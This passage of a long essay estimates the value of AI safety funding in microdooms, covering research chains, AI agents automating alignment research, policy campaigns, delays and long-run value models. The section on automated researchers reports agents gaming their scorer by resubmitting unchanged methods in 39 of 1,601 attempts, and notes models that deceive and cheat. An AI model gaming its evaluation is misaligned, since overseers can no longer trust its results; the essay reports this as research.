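The product is 0.6%, so the project removes 60 microdooms in expectation, or 3 per research year.

Adding steps to such a chain quickly shrinks the estimate. A sceptic might add a 50% chance that the technique still works on much more capable models and a 50% chance that developers apply it competently. Together, these reasonable-sounding factors cut the result to 15 microdooms. But if the analyst already had the more capable models in mind when giving the agenda a 20% chance of being sound, adding the first factor counts the same doubt twice. Analysts can also easily forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Developers might adopt 40% of all safety techniques but 80% of those that demonstrably work and arrive in time, and using 80% would double the answer.

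The chain also covers only one route to success. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team's test methods prove useful whatever happens to the agenda, and that this would be worth 500 microdooms. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone trained on the project later does work worth 200 microdooms elsewhere. These routes add 50 and 40 microdooms, and the total rises from 60 to 150. An estimate that follows only the planned route would be too low by a factor of 2.5. (Leaving out routes to harm has the opposite effect.)

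Dividing credit is another difficulty. If a result depends on two teams, both can truthfully say the result wouldn't have happened without them, and a funder who adds up their estimates counts the same benefit twice. As a rough fix, Sempere suggests marking down an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps a result needs.

It helps to check a chain against the top-down figure. At 3 microdooms per research year, a field of 1,100 people would lower risk by about 1.7 percentage points in five years, just under Sempere's upper limit. Including the extra routes raises the reduction to about 4 points, well above the limit. An analyst who accepts his limit must then either explain why this project is better than the typical one or lower some of the probabilities.

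One older online calculator estimates an individual's effect differently, by treating safety as a race against AI capabilities. The default settings are that an organisation does 5% of the field's safety work and that one more employee speeds up that organisation by 1%, which speeds up the field by 0.05%. The 1% is low because the next-best applicant would have done the job nearly as well. If the field needed 20 years to make AI safe, it would finish about four days sooner, and the new employee would make a difference only if dangerous AI arrived during those four days. With a 5% chance of arrival in any given year, the probability of that is about 500 in a million.

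This estimate is much higher than most of the others, largely because a race model assumes that safety research finishes on a particular day and then removes all the danger. One user couldn't picture what it would look like to have "solved" safety 20 years early. Another thought the defaults were too high, while people the creator had consulted thought they were too low, and the creator had no way to settle the disagreement.

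### Two estimates from 2026

Two amateur estimates from 2026 show which inputs matter most. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, using deliberately modest inputs, estimated that he would have to donate about $5 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities to match a career in AI safety research. Someone else estimated how many lives an hour of safety work saves, with a low case and a middle case. The last two rows of the table convert both estimates into microdooms.

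| Input | Student's calculator | Hourly estimate, low | Hourly estimate, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | No separate input | No separate input |
| Effect of research | 5% less risk per doubling of research years | 1% chance of removing 1 point | 50% chance of removing 5 points |
| Size of the field | 15,000 adjusted research years | 10,000 people | 2,500 people |
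| Years worked | 3.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Share that wouldn't have happened anyway | 30% | No input | No input |
| Microdooms per researcher | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Microdooms per year worked | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2 |

The student would graduate in 2029 and expected AI to match human abilities around 2033, so his career would last only 3.6 years. Using data on Norwegian academics, he rated a beginner at 30% of average productivity for two years and 70% after that, which makes 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or 1.7 adjusted research years. (His listed inputs multiply out to about 0.02 microdooms. The published total, $13.6 million at $4,000 a life with 90 billion lives at stake, implies the 0.04 in the table.)

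The student attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could no longer say where his number came from. Using 25% instead multiplies his result by 33, to about 1.3 microdooms per career. The forecaster thought the other inputs looked about right, and had independently reached a similar answer using the higher risk.

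The 30% for replaceability is a guess. The student supported it with figures showing that applications to the MATS training programme grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. These figures seem to be evidence against it, since a growing surplus of applicants makes any one of them easier to replace.

In the hourly estimate, saving one life takes a year of work in the low case and five minutes in the middle case, a difference of a factor of about 24,000. That factor is the product of differences in four assumptions, which are the effect of research (a factor of 250), the size of the field (4), the years of work (4), and the years of life at stake (6). The estimate has no input for how likely a catastrophe is, so "a 5% reduction" has to mean five percentage points. If it meant 5% of a 20% risk, the middle case would fall from 10 microdooms per researcher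 to 2.

More accurate headcounts would not have improved either estimate much. The student's answer depends mostly on the total risk, and the hourly estimate depends mostly on how far research reduces that risk.

### When AI systems do the research

All these methods assume that people do the research. The creator of the race calculator could not find a simple way to include AI systems that speed up safety work, and by 2026 that had become a serious omission. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, with more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

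Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can already measure, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each attempt by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score, and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

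The agents found a working method for each of the ten problems. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one problem, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

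An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the computers that train the models.

The contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison and suspect that researchers at leading AI companies would have done better. The work also comes from Anthropic, whose own model did the automated research. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

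More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well when they chose their own research direction as when they started from a human researcher's idea, with 30 runs in each group. All the agents had read the same human-written literature, however, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless. In a separate trial on flattery, removing the literature review lowered the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, though this compares only single runs.

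For a funder, the value of a human research year now depends much more on what the person does with it. If the earlier 20-year project worth 60 microdooms consists of looking for training methods that score well on existing tests, agents' help might raise the chance of finishing in time from 30% to 60%. But the chance that nobody else would have produced the result might drop from 25% to 5%, because anyone with $960 and some computers can run the same search. The project's value would then fall to 24 microdooms. If the team instead builds a test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody can yet measure, that chance may stay at 25%, and faster follow-up work by agents would raise the value to 120 microdooms.

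Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. People need to use more than one test, because methods that agents developed against a single test did not carry over to others. They also have to check for cheating, which the team found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

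The returns curve needs a similar correction. If agents did the work of 10,000 people and were perfect substitutes for them, n would rise from 1,100 to 11,100, and one more human career would be worth 1.6 microdooms instead of 16. For work that agents can't do, the human headcount is still the right n, but each person may get more done. A researcher who can hand over half the hours in a project can finish twice as many projects, and one who can hand over 90% can finish ten times as many. The 2023 QARY weights don't account for any of this, because they have separate entries for professors and students but none for agents.

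How far these corrections go depends on how much existential risk comes from failures that tests can measure. Closing 85% of the gap on tests of deception in a small model doesn't remove 85% of the danger from deceptive AI, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. Some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and experiments on those would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues expect safety to progress more slowly there than capabilities, because capabilities research gets feedback more easily. The chance of finishing in time, which rose from 30% to 60% in the example, could then fall below 30%.

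## Converting policy wins into lower risk

To compare a campaign for a bill with a fellowship, a funder has to estimate how much the campaign lowers existential risk. The simplest chain has three links:

*risk removed = added probability of adoption × probability of survival and enforcement × reduction in risk while in force*

A promise by an AI company fits the same formula, with the announcement in place of the vote.

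Suppose a $2 million campaign backs a bill that would make AI companies let outside testers examine their most capable models before anyone uses them, even inside the company. (All the numbers here are invented.) The campaign raises the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 23%. If the bill passes, there is a 60% chance that it will still be law when dangerous AI arrives and, in that case, a 50% chance that regulators will enforce it, for a combined chance of 30%. An enforced law would lower existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 microdooms. The campaign therefore removes 0.03 × 0.3 × 2,000 = 18 microdooms. The fellowship, whose numbers were also invented, removed 4 for the same money.

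One way to justify the 0.2 percentage point reduction is to assume a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, half of it from companies the law would cover. Testers would spot 8% of those catastrophes in the making, and someone would act on half of the warnings. That gives 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The 8% is as much of a guess as the effect of a research year, but the calculation lets readers see which number to dispute.

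The probability of adoption is easier to estimate, but it is easy to misread because legislators may pass something similar later if the bill fails this year. If there is a 40% chance that they do so before dangerous AI arrives, winning now makes a difference only in the other 60% of cases, which reduces the campaign's effect from 18 microdooms to about 11.

Strengthening one link can also weaken another. The bill's sponsor could drop the testing and ask companies only to report accidents. Companies would fight that less, so the same campaign might add 6 points to the chance of passing instead of 3, and the chance of survival and enforcement might be 60%. But if accident reports lower risk by only 200 microdooms, the campaign removes about 7 microdooms. A funder who counts laws passed would rate the campaign for the weaker bill twice as highly, although it lowers risk by less than half as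 much.

### Which policies would help

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made grants in AI governance since about 2015. In 2021 the person leading that work wrote that his team had struggled to find enough good grants, and that one main reason was that they didn't know which intermediate goals to fund. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. There were very few goals they agreed were even net-positive. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether slower AI progress lowers existential risk and how AI would be most likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, partly because the field had grown.

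These experts could not settle whether the last factor in the formula was positive or negative for most policies, which is a problem for the model as well as for the funder. Better polling on a bill's chances of passing would not have settled this. Open Philanthropy instead funded research, training, advice to people who might later have influence, and the few goals it considered clearly worthwhile, such as some lines of alignment research. It also had trouble commissioning research on the goals themselves, because few people shared its concern with the long-run future and the questions were hard to delegate to anyone who didn't.

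One reader replied that he had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as ensuring that the people in charge during an AI crisis are well equipped to make decisions. The grantmaker answered that there was no consensus even on goals like that, though people more often objected that they wouldn't matter much than that they would do harm. That distinction affects an estimate because a funder can afford to back several policies that turn out to be worthless if one of them works.

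Open Philanthropy then commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent it to 229 people it had reason to consider knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. They also described their overall plan for getting humanity through the development of very powerful AI, and estimated when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

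The survey defined an intermediate goal as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and directly actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. By this definition, outside testing of frontier models is an intermediate goal, and a campaign for one testing bill is an intervention.

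The announcement gives no ratings for the 53 goals. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, which readers at first had to request access to, and asks readers to follow a policy on sharing them. The ratings measure how strongly people favour each goal, so they might indicate whether achieving it would raise or lower risk, but not by how much.

A critic of this approach argued for starting from the end, "don't die to AI", reasoning back to what would have to happen, and getting other people to attack the result. The critic thought nobody should work out goals by running a survey, but accepted that a survey can show people in a field what the others think. The 0.2 points in the testing example came from reasoning backwards, and an analyst who wants a number has no real alternative. But according to the grantmaker, people had already done a fair amount of unpublished work of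 this kind, and it usually hadn't convinced anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions.

Later studies have found more agreement, at least on safety practices. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023, and found overwhelming support for pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that experts also favoured outside scrutiny and early evaluation, and that more than 60% of them backed the leading measures in each of four areas of risk. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round method to identify the tensions that European policymakers, researchers and NGOs still see.

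*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports all three. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is much more worried than Amodei, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Their disagreement is largely the old one about whether slower AI development is safer.

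### Three policies in 2026

Anthropic's pause pledge is an example of a policy that did not last. The company adopted its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready. That commitment lasted 29 months, until version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect without it on 24 February 2026.

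According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or strong evidence that its rivals were taking robust precautions. If rivals press on with weaker protections, the company "will not necessarily delay".

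So the pledge gave way under competitive pressure, which is when a pause would matter most. A company has little reason to break a promise to pause when no competitor is close behind. An analyst in 2023 who gave the pledge a 70% chance of lasting, averaged over quiet and competitive years, would have needed a separate, lower estimate for the competitive years.

Anthropic still delayed training after the pledge ended. In November 2026 it moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if January proved too soon. No binding rule required the delay. This also weakens the case for the pledge, because a company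 that delays without a promise might have paused anyway, and the promise would then deserve less credit for any pause it appeared to cause.

The European Union's duties on high-risk AI systems are still law but have not taken effect. Many of them were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. An analyst who spread the risk evenly over the years up to December 2029 would have counted on 40 months of protection from the earlier group and now gets 24, so the estimated benefit drops by 40%. Anyone who expects the danger to come before December 2027 gets nothing. (These duties largely concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so their effect on existential risk was probably small to begin with.)

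The White House accord of September 2026 is weakest on enforcement, because the companies signed it voluntarily and it is not legally enforceable. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company to check what it does. Anthropic had already committed to this, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI quickly did the same. The accord therefore adds little to the chance of adoption at those two companies, though it may have more effect on the other signatories. Evaluators would at least notice a broken promise, which gives the accord some force. But a funder who assigns it the 50% chance of enforcement used for the testing bill should be able to say what would happen to a company that ignored the evaluators.

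### Evidence that laws last

Policies elsewhere have often lasted much longer than these. One economist collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, each decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Policies that barely passed should be like those that barely failed in most other ways, so if more of the ones that passed are in place decades later, the vote is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

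A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that barely failed. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in place by an estimated 40-plus percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. Many losing proposals passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, and then the share in place levelled off. The pattern was similar across topics, for policies of differing importance, and in smaller samples of national legislation and foreign referendums. The economist attributes it to people no longer paying attention after the vote, and there was no sign that they changed their minds to fit the new law.

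Charity analysts had commonly assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. If a win raised the chance of the policy being in force by only 40 percentage points throughout the first century, it would add 40 years. The economist thinks the total is likely to be 100 years or more once later years are included. One commenter objected that analysts may choose five years because policies can become irrelevant, in which case replacing five with 100 without lowering the yearly benefit would overstate the total. The economist agreed that the two figures depend on each other but still considered five to ten years far too short for most issues.

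Most of this gain disappears for AI. If dangerous AI arrives in eight years, a law can provide at most eight years of protection beforehand, so replacing the five-year assumption raises the estimate by at most 60%. The study is more useful for estimating the chance that a law is still in force when dangerous AI arrives. Nearly 80% of narrow winners are still in place after a century, so a 60% chance of lasting eight years looks pessimistic for an ordinary statute. Raising that chance to 80% would increase the testing campaign's effect from 18 microdooms to 24.

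There are reasons not to use a higher estimate. Policies persisted less when more public interest was expected after the vote, and interest in AI shows little sign of fading. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller at 100 years, because more of them would have passed eventually anyway. In the US Congress, failed proposals often came back in a weaker form. The study tracked whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place, and a law can stay in place for decades while regulators barely enforce it.

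President Biden's October 2023 executive order on the safe development and use of AI is already defunct, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. State laws, the kind the referendum study mostly covers, now face federal opposition. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a task force set up to challenge them in court and restrictions on federal funding for states that don't comply. The economist guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that companies' promises persist less than laws.

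### What a year of delay is worth

A one-year delay in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is the hardest policy win to convert into lower risk. A funder has to estimate how much delay a policy causes before asking whether the delay is good, and changes to a company's schedule are a poor guide. Anthropic postponed one training run by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Lifland reports that his group's model gives a resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

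Waiting periods do better in the same model. Under this kind of rule, a company could not use a new model to help build more capable ones until some weeks after finishing it. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out 14 days. Lifland expects the longer period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer period generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the delay stays roughly proportional to the length of the waiting period, delaying the automation of office work by a year would take a waiting period of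 about seven months.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes the case for wanting that year. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other uses he has in mind, including better testing and research into what happens inside models. It also mentions that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so he is not a neutral judge of how fast his industry should move.

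The most detailed account of the downsides is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom assumes that such AI would either kill everyone or cure ageing and disease. People have an average of 40 years left to live without it and about 1,400 if all goes well, which is the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death never rises above that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give more expected years of life at any risk of catastrophe below 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

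A funder needs the following estimates to put the two sides together:

| To estimate | Counts for or against delay | Figure or view so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI risk from a year's work | For | Large after one or two years (Amodei); many years needed for very low risk (Lifland) |
| Better public decisions about AI | For | No figure; Amodei expects deliberation to need time |
| Deaths that AI could have prevented | Against | 170,000 people die each day (Bostrom), or 62 million a year |
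| Better lives postponed | Against | Bostrom tries a case in which life becomes twice as good |
| Other dangers while waiting, such as war or new bioweapons | Against | More likely to rise than fall as AI nears the critical level (Bostrom) |
| Lead lost to less careful developers | Against | No figure; Lifland puts the US lead over China at far less than the many years he thinks necessary |

With Bostrom's assumptions it is possible to work out how much safety a year has to buy. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the launch happens now. People alive today can then expect 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average. An average of 40 years left, at a constant death rate, means that 2.5% of people die during a year of waiting. Launching a year later gives them:

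*0.975 × (1 − new risk) × 1,400 + about 1 for the year itself*

This exceeds 1,120 only if the new risk is below about 18%, so the year has to lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% is too high for a single year, because only about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year. With 0.8%, a reduction of about 0.6 points is enough.

An analyst can check either threshold against the value of research. If 1,100 people work on AI safety and each research year removes 1 to 3 microdooms, as in the earlier examples, an extra year of their work removes only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of risk. To remove two points, each research year would have to be worth 18 microdooms. Someone who values research at 1 microdoom per research year and a year of delay at two points is inconsistent, unless the extra year brings more than the usual research. It might, because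 AI agents now do some of the work, researchers have better models to study, and companies can reassign people. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after sufficiently capable AI exists but before its general release, because researchers can then test the system itself. In his model, this fastest period lasts weeks or months, good progress continues for about a year, and then returns diminish. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and pause there, sometimes for months and sometimes for a few years. A funder who pays for a year of delay too early may therefore get a year in which safety research moves slowly. Lifland's reason for pausing soon is to show China that the United States is serious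 and to leave time for the two countries to negotiate a slowdown.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Replying to comments on the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only people alive now is the correct approach. Including later generations makes a year of ordinary deaths much less important relative to extinction. A funder whose final measure is existential risk alone gives those deaths no weight, so the choice of measure can settle the question before any inputs are estimated.

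Funding a campaign for a delay does little good if the campaign can't make the delay more likely, even if the delay itself would be valuable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, but Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concludes that it won't happen. However, a campaign might need to change those odds only slightly to match the testing campaign, which removed 18 microdooms by adding 3 percentage points. If a year of delay removes two points of risk and has the same 30% chance of survival and enforcement as the testing bill, a campaign that makes the delay 0.3 percentage points more likely removes just as much risk. If the delay instead lets a less careful developer take the lead and raises risk by two points, the same campaign adds 18 microdooms.

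## Converting lower risk into long-run value

The testing campaign in the earlier example removed 18 microdooms. The value of that reduction depends on which people a funder counts and on how long humanity would last if it survived AI. Under the assumptions below, removing one microdoom is worth from about 8,000 to about 10 million lives.

### People alive now

The smallest of these measures counts only people alive today, as the fellowship example did, and under it, one microdoom equals 8,000 lives. The testing campaign therefore saves 144,000 lives for $2 million, or one for every $14.

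This figure doesn't depend on any view about future generations, but it assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone. If a quarter of the risk comes from catastrophes that people live through, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, a microdoom saves 6,000 lives and also prevents a great deal of misery that a count of lives leaves out. The figure is also slightly lower for later catastrophes. About 0.8% of people die each year, so 15% of those alive now will have died of other causes within 20 years, and a microdoom would save only about 6,800 of them from a catastrophe at that point. Counting years of life instead of lives requires a larger correction, because the survivors will also be 20 years older.

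None of this changes the comparison with malaria nets much, since saving a life with nets costs hundreds of times the campaign's $14. A funder who believes the campaign's invented inputs can prefer it to nets without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet. Funders who doubt those inputs should dispute them directly.

### A price in dollars

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on the same measure. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP.

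The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk for certain, which no amount of spending can do. Jones therefore splits the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't:

*remaining risk = fixed part + removable part × share left after spending*

In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would halve the removable part that remained. Jones then looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar spent on safety is worth as much as one more dollar of consumption.

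Optimal spending in the baseline case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Since all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In the runs where it was zero, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. If people also care about a future population as large as today's, the share of runs that justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year rises to 84%.

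Jones has no data on how much spending lowers the risk, so this model contains the same kind of guess as every estimate in the last two sections. The March 2025 version also seems to recommend more spending than its own assumptions support. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return about 40 cents each. The recommendation is probably too high because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year when it calculates the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline case would be zero.

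The self-interested case for spending still holds, because Jones's baseline is extremely pessimistic about what money can do. American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so a microdoom costs nearly $12 billion under that baseline. Sempere's least favourable estimate for the safety field so far was $1.25 billion per basis point, or $12.5 million per microdoom, which is about 900 times cheaper. Removing a microdoom saves about 340 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at the official rate, so at Sempere's price the spending is easily worthwhile for Americans alone. But his price comes from a small field, and nobody knows whether it would hold at $290 billion a year, or 1% of American GDP.

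### Future people at a constant risk

Many people who work on existential risk care about it mainly because extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) argues that thinking the risk is high is often a reason to value reducing it less, though it may seem to be a reason to value it more.

The argument starts from a simple model, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this one, a chance of 1 − *r* of getting *v* for the next, and so on:

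*value of surviving this century = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r*

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, surviving this one would be worth six centuries.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so:

*value of the project = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

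Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A pessimist sees more risk to remove but also expects humanity to die out sooner afterwards, and these two effects exactly offset each other. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

When a project's effect is given in microdooms, a higher estimate of the risk lowers the project's estimated value. One microdoom is worth a millionth of *v* ÷ *r*, so it is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% per century as at 0.2%.

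Suppose that 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years. A century then contains 10 billion lives. If the risk is one in six in every century, the expected total is 60 billion lives, and averting a microdoom is worth a millionth of that, or 60,000 lives. Counting all future people as well as those alive now raises the value by a factor of only 7.5.

The increase is so small because extinction is certain in the long run if the risk never falls, and a project this century can only postpone it.

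Thorstad tries several ways of making the model more favourable. Future centuries might be better than this one or have more people. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. These values are still modest, and growth widens the gap between pessimistic and optimistic estimates, because most of the value now lies in centuries that a pessimist doesn't expect anyone to reach. With the same squared growth and a risk of 0.2%, a 10% cut is worth about 50,000*v*.

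A project might also make every later century safer. Cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of *v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Few grants could plausibly achieve either reduction.

### Whether the risk will fall

The value of a microdoom rises enormously if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If only this century is dangerous and every later one has a lower risk, *s*, surviving this century is worth *v* ÷ *s*, and the project's value becomes:

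*(f × r) × (v ÷ s) = f × v × (r ÷ s)*

If the risk is one in six this century and 0.1% in each later century, *r* ÷ *s* is 167, so the same cut in risk is worth 167 times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at one in six every century.

The table applies the model to one microdoom removed this century. Each dangerous century has a one-in-six risk.

| Assumption | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Lives per microdoom |
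|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | – | 8,000 |
| Every century is dangerous | 6 | 60,000 |
| 20 dangerous centuries, then 0.1% per century | 37 | 370,000 |
| One dangerous century, then 1% per century | 100 | 1 million |
| Five dangerous centuries, then 0.1% per century | 485 | 4.9 million |
| One dangerous century, then 0.1% per century | 1,000 | 10 million |

Counting future people multiplies the value of lowering risk a thousandfold only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should work hard to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die before the year ends whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

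The risk might fall if humanity becomes wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord describes humanity as an immature agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail and doubts that such changes could be large enough. Some countries contain more than 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to act for all humanity, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect. It might then take existential risk 20 times as seriously, but in the example above the risk itself must fall 167-fold.

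Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument from economic growth. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, much as some economists think pollution does as countries develop. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could direct them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, while real countries have an incentive to leave the cost to one another.

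Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but that would barely reduce total existential risk. Ord estimates the total at one in six over the next century, and all natural risks together at one in 10,000. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars. The distances between stars offer better protection, but people won't live around many stars for thousands of years.

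Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to a funder of AI safety, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period. If most of this century's risk comes from building the first AI systems that are more capable than people, then much of that risk may be over once someone has built them safely. Those systems could also help to prevent war and detect new pathogens. But developers will keep building more capable systems, each of which might be dangerous in a new way, and AI may invent weapons faster than defences. A single authority powerful enough to suppress every such danger might itself be a catastrophe. The value of AI safety work depends more on whether AI would end the dangerous period than on any headcount or budget figure.

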